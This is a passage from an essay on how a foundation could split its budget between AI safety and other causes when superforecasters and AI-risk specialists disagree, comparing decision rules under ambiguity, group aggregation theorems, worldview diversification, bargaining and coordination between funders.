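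A set of probabilities can also represent indecision, which differs from indifference. If a board is indifferent between two grants, adding $1,000 of benefit to one should make the board choose it, but an undecided board may remain undecided.

The range can't be unlimited, though. If a board accepts every weight on the insiders from 0 to 100%, ordinary evidence leaves the range unchanged, because every weight in it is the updated value of some starting weight. But evidence ten times more likely if the insiders are right than if they are wrong would shift a range of 2% to 90% to between 17% and 99%.

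### One budget under several rules

Take an invented case. A dollar spent on AI safety does 10 units of good if the insiders are right about the risk and 0.5 units if the superforecasters are. A dollar spent on the alternative, perhaps a health programme, does 1 unit either way. If a share x of the budget goes to AI safety, the good done per dollar is

insiders right: 10x + (1 − x) = 1 + 9x

superforecasters right: 0.5x + (1 − x) = 1 − 0.5x.

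At even weights, a dollar of AI safety does 5.25 units of good on average, so maximising expected value puts the whole budget there. It does so whenever the weight on the insiders is above 1 in 19, or about 5.3%. (Each dollar here does as much good as the last. With diminishing returns, expected value would also recommend a split.)

A board with a range of weights could act only when every weight in the range supports the same choice. The economist Truman Bewley developed this test, and *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice that passes it "objectively rational". If the range is 10% to 90%, the board would choose AI safety, because every weight is above 5.3%. A range from 2% to 90% extends below 5.3%, so the test gives no answer, even though the board still has to spend the money.

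**Maximin expected utility** always gives an answer. The funder calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) derives the rule from conditions on a person's choices.

The maximin rule can explain a well-known betting pattern. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they are maximising expected value, no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Maximin fits both because in the worst case there are no blue marbles, while "blue or yellow" is certain to cover 60.

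Suppose the board accepts every weight on the specialists' view from 0 to 100%. The worst case for any AI safety spending is that the superforecasters are right, which leaves 1 − 0.5x, so under maximin the board spends nothing on AI safety. If the range is 10% to 90%, it spends the whole budget on AI safety. The allocation therefore depends entirely on the lowest weight that any trustee insists on including.

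The rule's best-known fault is excessive caution. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems* (2023) proves that maximin keeps the status quo whatever the data show, for a class of policy choices in which data can only partly reveal the effects. Maximin's caution depends on having a safe alternative. If the health programme were equally uncertain, doing 0.5 units when the insiders are right and 10 when they are wrong, maximin would split the money evenly. The forum post *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* reaches the same conclusion for donors whose options are all highly and similarly uncertain.

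**The Hurwicz mixture**, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, also takes account of the best case:

value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case,

where α measures pessimism. Here it puts everything into AI safety unless α is above about 95%. The difficulty is choosing α. With only two possibilities, 1 − α does exactly the job of a probability that the insiders are right, so trustees who couldn't agree on a probability now have to agree on a degree of pessimism. With more possibilities, the rule ignores everything between the extremes.

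**Smooth ambiguity aversion** doesn't jump between all and nothing. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate how uncertain people are about the right probability from how much they dislike that uncertainty. For two views with weights μ₁ and μ₂, and expected good v₁ and v₂, the value of an option is

μ₁ × φ(v₁) + μ₂ × φ(v₂).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as v rises, a loss under one view counts for more than an equal gain under the other. With even weights, the best share for AI safety is 94% if φ is a logarithm and 29% if φ(v) = −1/v, which is more sharply curved. A board has little basis for preferring one of these curves, and it also needs the weights μ₁ and μ₂, which it couldn't agree on.

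**Minimax regret** compares each choice with the best one the funder could have made had it known who was right. If the insiders are right, the best choice does 10 units, so the regret is 10 − (1 + 9x) = 9(1 − x). If the superforecasters are right, the best choice does 1 unit, and the regret is 0.5x. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

9(1 − x) = 0.5x, so x = 18/19, or about 95%.

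The worst regret is then 0.47 units per dollar, compared with 9 for a funder that spends nothing on AI safety and 0.5 for one that spends everything on it. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, uses this rule to choose between policies when the evidence shows only part of their effects. Manski's earlier work treats the rule as a reason to diversify. It adds that a government that tries several policies at once can learn from the results and adjust the shares.

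In this case, minimax regret diversifies only slightly and puts most of the money where the stakes are higher. It would still give AI safety 90% even if that spending did no good at all when the superforecasters were right. An insider who persuaded the board to replace 10 units with 100 would raise the share to 99.5%, even if nobody thought 100 units likely.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, addresses the rule's most awkward feature, which is that an option the funder rejects can change its choice between the others. Suppose the funder must put its whole budget into one cause. AI safety has a worst regret of 0.5 and the health programme has 9, so it picks AI safety. Now add a long-term building project that does 10 units per dollar if the superforecasters are right and nothing if the insiders are. The worst regrets become 9.5 for AI safety, 9 for the health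 programme and 10 for the building project. The funder switches to the health programme, although neither original cause has changed. A board that uses minimax regret should therefore settle its list of options before it sees the results.

### Good done or total welfare

The maximin result above counted only the good that the funder's money does. A funder might instead care about how well the world goes overall, whoever is responsible. Suppose a world without any AI catastrophe is worth 1,000 units, and use the risk estimates from the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%. Before the funder spends anything, the world's expected value is 800 units if the insiders are right and 998.8 if the superforecasters are. Adding the effect of one dollar gives:

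| Where the dollar goes | Total if insiders are right | Total if superforecasters are right |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 801 | 999.8 |
| AI safety | 810 | 999.3 |

The worst case is now the high-risk world, where AI safety does more good, so maximin puts the whole budget into AI safety. The same rule and facts previously led to no AI safety funding.

The next table shows the AI safety share under both descriptions. For the rules that use a range, the range covers every weight from 0 to 100%.

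| Rule | Counting good done | Counting total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, even weights | 100% | 100% |
| Maximin | 0% | 100% |
| Hurwicz, α = 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Smooth ambiguity, even weights, φ = log v | 94% | 100% |
| Smooth ambiguity, even weights, φ = −1/v | 29% | 100% |
| Minimax regret | 95% | 95% |

Expected value and minimax regret compare options within the same possible world, so the value that world had beforehand cancels out and does not affect the result. This helps a board whose members describe their purpose in different ways.

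Maximin, which picks the option with the best worst case, is a poor rule for this dispute because it can let someone with an extreme opinion and little evidence control the budget. Total welfare seems the better measure for a funder that cares more about people than about its own record, since the people it helps have no reason to mind whether its grants made the difference. But with that measure, the most alarming view in the set determines the choice. If a trustee added the possibility of a 60% risk of nuclear catastrophe, that would become the worst case, and the rule could send all the money to preventing nuclear war. If the funder instead counts only the good its own grants do, whoever thinks least of a grant has the same power.

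### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed a method called robust decision making. It starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which that plan would fail, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then look for the best plan. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the method as designed for "deep uncertainty", in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to results or how likely future events are. The method doesn't try to reduce the choice to a formula.

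Decision makers first list their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions that the failures have in common. The group then compares the options, or designs new ones that avoid those failures, and repeats the process until it is satisfied.

A water agency in Southern California used the method to test a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. In about 120 of 200 simulated futures, the plan cost at least 20% more than expected. This happened only when three conditions occurred together: less rain fell, less of it soaked into the ground, and climate affected imported water more than expected. The number of expensive futures fell to about 30 when the plan kept the same early steps but had the agency check supply against demand every five years and correct any large gap. Adding some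 extra recycling and storage reduced the number to 25, and the agency chose that version. Lempert and colleagues report that even people who doubted climate change supported the plan.

The method can also show that an argument depends on one doubtful assumption. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it Congress would give uninsured victims nothing after a large attack. RAND varied 17 uncertain quantities and found that the cost to taxpayers depended most on the likelihood of a large attack and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. The guarantee saved taxpayers money for almost any share other than the zero that the agencies had assumed.

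A board might start setting its AI safety budget by choosing a target for each possible world. Suppose it wants at least 4 units of good per dollar if the insiders are right and at least 0.8 if the superforecasters are. By the formulas above, the AI safety share must then be between 33% and 40%. If a trustee insists on 0.9 units instead of 0.8, the maximum falls to 20% and no split meets both targets. The board would then have to lower a target or find a better grant, such as one that does some good in either world.

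Trustees may find it easier to agree on targets than on probabilities, but setting targets still involves judging how likely each world is. Requiring 4 units in the insiders' world makes sense only if that world is likely enough to justify giving something up elsewhere. The number of simulated futures in which a plan fails does not measure its chance of failing, because analysts choose the futures to cover what is plausible, without weighting them by likelihood. The method is most useful for finding which assumptions a budget depends on, and the board still has to use its judgement to make the final choice.

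### A board whose members also want different things

These rules treat the funder as one decision maker with unsettled beliefs. But the members of a board may differ in their values as well as their beliefs, for instance over how much the welfare of future generations matters. If the board averages its members' probabilities and values separately, then chooses the option with the highest expected value, it can reject a grant that every member supports.

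Suppose two trustees, Ruth and Omar, are deciding whether to fund a campaign for a new agency to license powerful AI systems. Ruth wants AI to slow down and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency will slow it. Omar wants AI to speed up and thinks there is an 80% chance that the agency will speed it up by shielding companies from stricter laws. Each values the outcome they want at +1 and the other at −1, and the campaign costs 0.1 on the same scale. Both expect a net value of 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.5, so both vote for the grant. But if the board averages their probabilities and their values, it gives the agency a 50% chance of slowing AI and values either outcome at zero. It then expects a net value of −0.1 and turns down the grant.

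Different weights could fix the problem for this grant but would cause it in other cases. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, show that the problem is general. They look for a procedure that bases the group's probabilities only on the members' probabilities, and its values only on the members' values. The group must adopt any probability that all its members share, and must never choose an option when every member prefers another (the Pareto principle). The only procedures that meet all these conditions take the group's probabilities from a single member, whatever the others think.

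*Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) derives a similar result from more basic assumptions about rational choice. If the group must follow any strict preference that all its members share, then under certain technical conditions one member has to dictate either the group's probabilities or its values. If the group must also follow a member's preference when all the others are indifferent, as a stronger version of the Pareto principle requires, no procedure works.

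These theorems have an exception when the members share the same values or the same probabilities. Trustees who agree about what matters and disagree only about the risk can average their probabilities without ever overruling a unanimous preference. The theorems are therefore less of a problem for such a board than for one that also disagrees about whether to count people who don't exist yet.

Averaging still leaves the problem that the weights must change as evidence arrives. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group can act as a rational individual, both at one moment and over time, only if it takes the arithmetic average of its members' values and the geometric average of their beliefs. This requires a weaker form of the Pareto principle, so the group may overrule some unanimous preferences.

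### Agreement for opposite reasons

Ruth and Omar's agreement may not have deserved respect in the first place. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) gives the example of a small, poor country that could have a free bridge to a rich neighbour. Half the population wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods to come in and end the old way of life. The other half wants it because it expects traffic to be light and the old way of life to survive. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside organisation no reason to build the bridge, since their reasons contradict each other.

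Even people who agree for the same reasons can mislead an observer. In an example Mongin also uses, two people each draw a ball from an urn of mostly black balls, look at it privately and put it back. Each is then asked whether the two balls probably had different colours. Anyone who drew a white ball will say yes, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say yes, both must have drawn white, so the colours were certainly the same. A funder whose advisers all support a grant should therefore ask what each of them knows before counting their votes.

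Economists have proposed narrower versions of the Pareto principle that ignore spurious agreement. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to choices whose outcomes depend on events to which everybody gives the same probability. This removes the impossibility, and the group can average both beliefs and values. However, the narrower principle gives no weight to unanimity in disputes like the one over AI risk.

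*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) keeps more of the original principle. Under its test, a change is an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it, and if there is at least one probability they could all share and still prefer it. A bet on the price of oil fails because no shared forecast could make both sides expect to win. An investment in an inventor's company passes, even if the inventor is far more optimistic than the investor, because both would still want the deal at the inventor's probability. Ruth and Omar's case fails because she needs the agency to be more likely to slow AI than to speed it up, and he needs the reverse.

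The test is easy to manipulate because the shared probability needn't be one that anybody holds. Almost any proposal would pass if someone added a remote possibility in which it makes everyone extremely happy. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may also be too strict for people who lack precise probabilities.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, offer a test that doesn't require unanimity. It approves or rejects a choice only if the verdict is the same under each member's probabilities and under every weighted average of them. In their example, Joe is 90% sure that a pillow contains natural down and Bob is 90% sure that it doesn't. They bet $100 and have to cut the pillow open to settle it, and the winner must then replace it for $50. Each expects to gain $35. But whoever is right,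 they lose $50 between them, so an outsider can call the bet wasteful without knowing what the pillow contains. The licensing campaign fails the test in the same way if the trustees' values count equally, because it costs 0.1 and its other effects cancel out.

A foundation could make a similar mistake if it gave money to two opposing campaigns, each confident of defeating the other. The test often can't settle the main question of how much to spend on AI safety. In the worked example, it favours AI safety if the trustees' weights on the insiders range from 10% to 90%, but gives no result if they range from 2% to 90%. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) extends the approach to a planner who suspects that all the members' beliefs are mistaken. A funder choosing between two unproven groups has some reason to consider that possibility.

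### The case for a single probability

The standard reply is that a rational decision maker needs a single probability, because anyone without one can end up with a guaranteed loss. In 2023 forecasts, the median sceptic gave a 1% chance that METR or a similar group would find the three dangerous abilities by 2030, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. If a foundation let one department use each figure, the first would pay $99 for a ticket worth $100 if the finding doesn't occur, and the second would pay $25 for a ticket worth $100 if it does. Together they would pay $124 for a guaranteed $100.

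The sure-loss argument is a good reason not to use different probabilities in different departments, but it doesn't work against a cautious board that keeps the whole range. Such a board would pay at most $1 for the first ticket and $75 for the second, a total of $76 for two tickets that together guarantee $100. Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities, criticises both this argument and the theorems that derive a single probability from a person's preferences.

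The cautious board can still miss a certain gain. If a seller offers the tickets one at a time for $10 and $85, the board may refuse each of them, though together they cost $95 and are certain to pay $100. Elga used a similar pair of bets to argue that beliefs should be precise. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler replied that some rules for sets of probabilities forbid refusing both bets. Others made the same reply, and Elga conceded the point. A funder can protect itself more simply by assessing its grants together, because two grants that look too risky separately may cover each other's failures.

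A harder problem arises when information arrives between two decisions. Someone writes a claim on one side of a coin and its denial on the other, putting the true statement on the heads side, then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. A trustee who knows nothing about the claim pays $40 for a ticket worth $100 if the coin lands heads. The coin lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads only if the claim is true. As far as she knows, the chance of that could be anything from 0 to 100%. If she uses maximin, she now values the ticket at its worst case, which is zero, and will sell it for $1. She would have done the same if the denial had faced up, so she is certain to lose $39.

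She could avoid the loss by refusing to look at the coin, but then she would be turning down free information. She could also commit at the start to keeping the ticket whatever she saw. Maximin stays consistent over time for some sets of probabilities if the order in which information arrives is fixed in advance. A foundation can make a similar commitment by adopting a plan for several years and writing down beforehand which findings would change it. Otherwise it may start a research programme and then cancel it after news that, by its own reasoning, should have made no difference.

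Critics of the alternative rules can also point out that a budget implies something about the board's beliefs, whatever rule produced it. In the worked example, putting nothing into AI safety makes sense for someone maximising expected value only if the insiders have at most a 1-in-19 chance of being right. A board can ask its trustees whether the chance is higher than that. A trustee who puts it at 10% and another who puts it at 90% would both say yes, and they could then fund AI safety without agreeing on a more precise figure.

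## Dividing a budget between conflicting views

A board can also leave the disagreement unsettled and give each view part of the budget. Open Philanthropy adopted this approach and called it worldview diversification. In *Worldview diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, values, or how to reason when both are uncertain. For example, people who think a chicken's suffering matters nearly as much as a person's will rate farm-animal campaigns far above health charities, while people who think it doesn't matter will consider the same campaigns a waste. The foundation chose to allocate substantial money to every worldview it found highly plausible.

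The foundation, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, still divides its money this way. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews. The first favours measurable gains in health and wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people. Another prioritises preventing unlikely events that would do extraordinary harm. The other two prioritise scientific and technological progress, and animals.

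None of the four is the insiders' view or the superforecasters' view. Two people who both want to prevent catastrophes can still put the risk from AI at 0.12% and 20%. Inside the foundation, they would disagree first about how to split the catastrophic-risk money between AI and other risks, such as pandemics. Whether their disagreement should also change the total budget for catastrophic risks depends on the reasons for diversifying.

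### Which reasons apply to a probability

The reason for dividing a budget that Coefficient Giving finds most compelling is that moral views may share no scale. If one person cares about all sentient beings and another about reciprocity between people alive today, there may be no common unit for what each calls good. It therefore sets each worldview's share of the budget largely by how credible it finds that worldview overall, and accepts that this won't maximise impact by any single standard.

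This doesn't carry over to a disagreement about a probability. Superforecasters and insiders are estimating the chance of the same deaths, so a funder can compare their views in lives saved. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) defend dividing money between moral theories in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, but they note that in ordinary cases of uncertainty about facts, the outcomes do share a scale, such as dollars at a casino table.

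Forecasters and AI risk specialists disagree partly about how far to trust long theoretical arguments, and no neutral test settles that. But both sides' methods produce a probability of the same event, so their estimates can be compared on a common scale. There may be no such scale for comparing views on whether to count people who don't exist yet, which would be a reason to divide a budget between those views even if everyone agreed about the risk.

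Diminishing returns are a good reason to split a budget between conflicting views, whatever they disagree about. Karnofsky imagines ten worldviews, where giving based on one of them does five times as much good per dollar as giving based on any of the others. He also supposes that giving ten times as much money does only twice as much good. Putting the whole budget into the best worldview then achieves 10 units of good, while an even split achieves 14.

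Diminishing returns justify splitting the budget, but the shares should depend on each worldview's estimated value rather than being equal. If marginal value falls smoothly at the rate in Karnofsky's example (η of about 0.7 in the earlier formula), the best worldview should get 53% of the budget, ten times as much as each of the others. This raises the total good to 15.7 units. If the best worldview's estimated advantage falls from five times to two and a half times, its share should fall to 29%.

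Karnofsky also imagines people with different values making an agreement before they know who will be rich. Each might promise that, if they end up with most of the money, they will fund the others' favourite causes until returns start to fall steeply. On Karnofsky's figures, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved, and everyone else benefits enormously. Two trustees with firm and opposite beliefs about AI might make the same agreement. A single funder who is unsure has less reason to, because they have nobody to be fair to and want to know which estimate is right.

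Option value is a reason to keep an AI safety team, because a foundation that closes its team in 2026 can't quickly rebuild it if the evidence changes in 2028. But keeping the option open needn't cost much. Open Philanthropy judged in 2016 that having one full-time staff member on a cause, with one to three colleagues giving informed feedback, brought a huge benefit, and that adding more people usually brought much less. Option value therefore supports a minimum programme, but not spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

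### Shares by credence

The simplest rule is to give each view a share of the budget equal to the funder's credence in it, meaning how likely the funder thinks it is to be right. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of Jane, who has 60% credence in a moral theory that rates deworming five times as highly as soup kitchens, and 40% in one that rates them the other way round. If Jane maximised expected value, she would give all her money to deworming. They find a 60:40 split more attractive, and note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way.

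The credence rule can go badly wrong when the dispute is about a probability. In the last section's invented case, a dollar does 1 unit of good in health and either 10 or 0.5 units in AI safety, depending on who is right. With those as starting values and η = 1, a board that gives the insiders a 30% chance of being right expects 3.35 units per dollar from AI safety. The best share for AI safety is then 77%, but the credence rule gives it 30%. At a 5% chance, the best share is still 49%, and the credence rule gives 5%.

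The two rules would divide the budget the same way if each cause did good only when the side favoring it was right, and if both causes then did the same amount of good. But malaria nets save children whoever is right about AI, so funders don't need to reserve a share of the budget for health in case the superforecasters are right.

### Bargaining from a fallback

Dividing money in proportion to credence can also waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is undecided between a theory on which more births are better and one on which fewer are better. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two donations cancel out, even though buying malaria nets would have been better than nothing according to both theories.

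Bargaining avoids this. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as if they were negotiating parties, and use a solution devised by the mathematician John Nash. It picks the settlement that maximises

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are how good each side thinks the settlement is, and d₁ and d₂ are how good each thinks the fallback is, which is what happens if they can't agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose the split by credence as the fallback, so the sides depart from it only when both gain.

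For example, two trustees, Nora and Peter, might have equal say over two programmes of $10 million each. Nora accepts the AI risk specialists' estimate of the risk and Peter accepts the superforecasters'. The AI programme can fund alignment research (Nora's preference) or work against the misuse of AI (Peter's). The health programme can fund preparation for AI-designed pandemics (Nora's preference) or malaria nets (Peter's). Nora values getting her way on the whole AI programme at 10 units and on the whole health programme at 2. Peter values getting his way on the AI programme at 3 units and on the health programme at 6.

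| Settlement | Nora | Peter | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback: both programmes split evenly | 6 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Nora decides the AI programme, Peter the health programme | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, but 10% of the AI programme goes to misuse | 9 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

The second row is the Nash solution. Each side gives up influence over the programme it cares less about, and both do better than under the even split. If they had bargained over the AI programme alone, they would have stayed at the fallback, because any change would have hurt one of them. Choosing how many decisions to bargain over at once is therefore difficult, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call a version of this problem the main challenge for bargaining approaches.

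Suppose Nora now multiplies both her figures by 100. The Nash solution stays the same, because it depends only on how each person ranks the options and on the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Kaczmarek and colleagues count this as a strength, since a theory can't dominate the budget just because it assigns astronomical stakes. That is reasonable when the units have no common meaning. But if Nora and Peter are both counting lives, and the board thinks each is equally likely to be right, the expected gain from Nora's choice on the health programme is 97 units (half the difference between 200 and 6). By bargaining, the board would give up that gain for the sake of agreement. Where a common scale exists, bargaining can settle an argument between people, but it is a poor way to work out what does the most good.

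### Agreement before the news arrives

The trustees could also agree on shares that change with events. One trigger could be METR or a similar group finding the three dangerous abilities by 2030, which the concerned group thought 25% likely and the sceptics 1%. Suppose AI safety now gets 40% of the budget. Nora and Peter could agree to cut this to 35%, and raise it to 65% if that happens. Nora, who puts the chance at 25%, would expect an average share of 42.5%, while Peter, who puts it at 1%, would expect 35.3%, so both prefer the deal to a fixed 40%.

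Some of that gain comes from a bet in which each side expects to profit from the other's mistake, but the deal could still be worth making without the bet. If both put the chance of the finding at 15%, the average share would be 39.5%, slightly below the present share, but more of the money would arrive in the situation where AI safety needs it most. Nora could reasonably accept that, and so could a single funder acting alone.

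### A parliament of views

A funder could also divide its budget by imagining a parliament in which each view has delegates in proportion to the funder's credence in it. Rethink Priorities built a simulation of such a parliament, with 19 invented projects and a choice of voting and bargaining methods. The researchers chose delegates to roughly match a 2019 survey of effective altruists, two-thirds of them utilitarians, and offered them nine of the projects.

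The results depended heavily on the method. Following the most popular view sent the money to projects against global catastrophes. Maximising the average value across views sent it to AI and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and the two methods based on bargaining or separate budgets spread the money widely. A board that adopts a parliament because it can't agree on a probability may end up arguing about which voting method to use instead.

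In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began to use a similar model with real donations. Its Cross-Cause Fund combines 14 worldviews and averages the results of nine methods. The model cuts the value of all non-AI work by 40%, because AI may cause a catastrophe or make that work pointless. A reader who thought the cut too small was told that raising it to 90% would give AI projects little more money. That increase would divide the value of non-AI work relative to AI work by six. In a simple two-cause budget with η = 1, a change of that size would raise AI safety's share from 20% to 60%.

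### Objections to fixed shares

The most important objection here is that an estimate can change a great deal without changing how the money is divided, as that result shows. The fund's staff explained that the split also depends on other factors, including attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and how the worldviews are combined. Keeping the budget steady when the estimate changes slightly lets grantees plan. But a funder that would set the same AI budget at the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% isn't basing that budget on the size of the risk.

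Fixed shares can also leave both causes worse off. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that the last grant a funder makes in each area implies an exchange rate between them, and that this rate changes as opportunities change. Suppose another $1 million would buy 4 units of good in AI safety and 2 in health this year, and the reverse next year. Moving $1 million from health to AI safety this year and $1 million back next year would give each cause 2 more units than fixed shares would.

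The obvious remedy is to let the programmes trade. Sempere accepts that this would work, but objects that the exchange rates would depend on who negotiates best. He would prefer to estimate directly how much a unit in one area is worth in the other. In the example, the funder could instead let the AI programme borrow $1 million from its own budget for next year and let the health programme save the same amount. This captures the whole gain without trading or comparing the two causes.

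Another objection is that the list of worldviews is arbitrary. If four worldviews got equal shares, the one focused on preventing catastrophes would get 25%. If it were split into one for AI and one for pandemics, the two together would get 40%. Setting shares by credence removes this problem, because the parts of a worldview together can't be more probable than the whole. Neither Karnofsky nor Coefficient Giving proposes equal shares. The content of each worldview is still arbitrary, though. Rethink Priorities' researchers spent many hours on theirs, found it hard to agree, and concluded that many views could plausibly be represented in several ways.

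### Starting from what others give

Investors have a method for acting on an opinion they only partly trust. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed it because the standard models of the time tended to produce badly behaved portfolios (*Global Portfolio Optimization*, 1992). It starts from the returns implied by a market in equilibrium, which they call a "neutral reference point" (*Global Asset Allocation*, 1991), and lets investors state views only on the assets they have views about.

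Hendricks, in *Practical Optimization*, gives the formulas for many assets at once. For a single asset they reduce to

new estimate = π + k × (v − π), with k = s / (s + ω).

Here π is the return that the market's allocation implies, v is the investor's own forecast, and s and ω are variances that measure the uncertainty in π and v respectively. The value of k ranges from 0, for an investor who has no confidence in the forecast and holds the market's allocation, to 1, for one who trusts it fully and ignores the market.

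A funder could do something similar. Suppose comparable funders give AI safety 40% of their money, and that this makes sense at a risk estimate of 20%. A new funder's own estimate is 1.7%. If k is one quarter and η = 1, its working estimate is 20% − 0.25 × 18.3%, or 15.4%, and it gives AI safety 34% of its money. If k is three quarters, the estimate is 6.3% and the share is 17%. This is the linear pool again, with the risk estimate implied by other funders' budgets as one of the two opinions.

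The neutral starting point is hard to find. In a market, someone who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it, and loses money if wrong. Prices therefore reflect the opinions of many people who have a reason to be careful. Nobody can sell AI safety short, and a donor who misjudges the risk doesn't go bankrupt. Coefficient Giving also supplies most of the field's money, so current spending largely reflects one foundation's opinion.

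The starting point also depends on which giving the funder counts. Simnegar's *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)* cites a November 2023 tally of the money that effective altruists direct. Work on the long-term future, which includes AI safety, had 16.2% of it. Without global health, which many in that community consider overfunded, the share would be 54.5%. As a share of all the world's charity, it would be close to zero. No starting point here is neutral in Black and Litterman's sense. Other funders' budgets are still some evidence, and a newcomer without a considered view should give them weight, but less if those funders all took advice from the same people.

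### Several funders at once

An investor copies the market to protect their own savings, but a funder has no such reason to copy other funders, because the cause's total funding is what matters to the people it wants to help. *Asset allocation and leverage for altruists with constraints* makes the same distinction between self-interested investors, who care how much money they have, and altruists, who care how much everyone who shares their values has. A funder can therefore use other funders' budgets to inform its view of the right total, but it should direct its own grants to where funding falls short of that total.

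Simnegar illustrates this with Alice, one of ten managers who each control $1 million of a shared fund. She wants the fund to hold 70% stocks and 30% bonds. The other nine have bought only stocks, so she should put her whole million into bonds.

A commenter on the post gave an example of what happens when everybody reasons like this. Of 100 managers with equal sums, half want only stocks and half want an even split between stocks and bonds. If each manager follows their own preference, the fund holds 75% stocks. If the second half buy only bonds to compensate for the first, the fund holds 50% stocks, as the second half wanted, and the first half's preference has no effect. Each manager also gains by hiding their plans and investing last.

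When funders disagree about AI risk and each adjusts its grants to what the other gives, the more sceptical funder can lose all influence over the total. Suppose a foundation with $300 million wants AI safety to receive $200 million in total, and a more sceptical one with $100 million thinks $50 million would be right. If each gave AI safety the same share of its own budget as it wants the field to get of their combined $400 million, AI safety would receive $162.5 million. If each instead adjusted its grants to bring the total as close as possible to its own target, the sceptical foundation would give nothing and the larger one would give $200 million. That total would stay the same if the smaller foundation raised its target to $150 million or cut it to zero.

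A smaller funder that changes its mind about the risk may therefore do more good by persuading the larger funder than by moving its own grants. Both would also do better to publish their target totals and the estimates behind them, and negotiate over the difference. Simnegar agrees that secrecy would be a terrible norm, although the post's reasoning implies that funders gain from it.

Coordination also greatly reduces each funder's need to diversify. A fund that supports only AI safety and another that supports only malaria nets can together make up a sensible portfolio, and each can hire specialists. But neither can see on its own when the combined portfolio has become lopsided. That task falls mainly to the largest donors, and one foundation is so large that the way it divides its own budget nearly determines total spending on AI safety.

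## Grants that both groups would support, and paying to learn more

How much to spend on AI safety and which grants to fund are separate decisions. A trustee who wants to spend $20 million and another who wants to spend $200 million may still agree on the first $20 million of grants. They can then limit their discussion to the grants that only one of them would make.

### A harm that both groups expect

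Superforecasters and AI experts agree most closely about smaller disasters. In the ninth wave of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of coming by 2035, so their forecasts imply an overall chance of roughly a third by that date.

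Forecasters most often expected the cause to be either AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by military systems. They thought transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less likely.

Some sceptics also think a low probability of catastrophe is reason enough to act. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) quotes a sceptic who wanted the same policy response whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

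But agreement about the smaller event can't justify a large budget by itself. Suppose one grant removes a hundredth of the chance of an accident that kills 50 people, and another removes a hundredth of the risk of extinction. If the accident has a 70% chance of happening, the first grant saves about a third of a life in expectation. The second saves 96,000 lives in expectation, even using the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of extinction risk. An accident could kill far more than 50 people, but most of the expected deaths would still come from the disputed risk. The shared forecast is more useful for finding grants that both sides would accept.

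Experts also seem to think affordable precautions would help. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports a study in which experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if organisations stay on their present course. MIT Sloan reports that the figure falls to 12% with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible harm, so we can infer little about extinction from its figures. The experts were also guessing how well the precautions would work.

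### Sorting grants by what they assume

A board can sort its grants by asking whether each would still be worth making if the chance of an existential catastrophe were 0.12%.

| Type of grant | Main benefit if the superforecasters are right | Does it need the insiders' estimate? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Less fraud and fewer attacks on infrastructure | No |
| Incident reporting | Lessons from accidents that both groups expect | No |
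| Biological defence | Protection against natural outbreaks as well as AI-assisted attacks | No |
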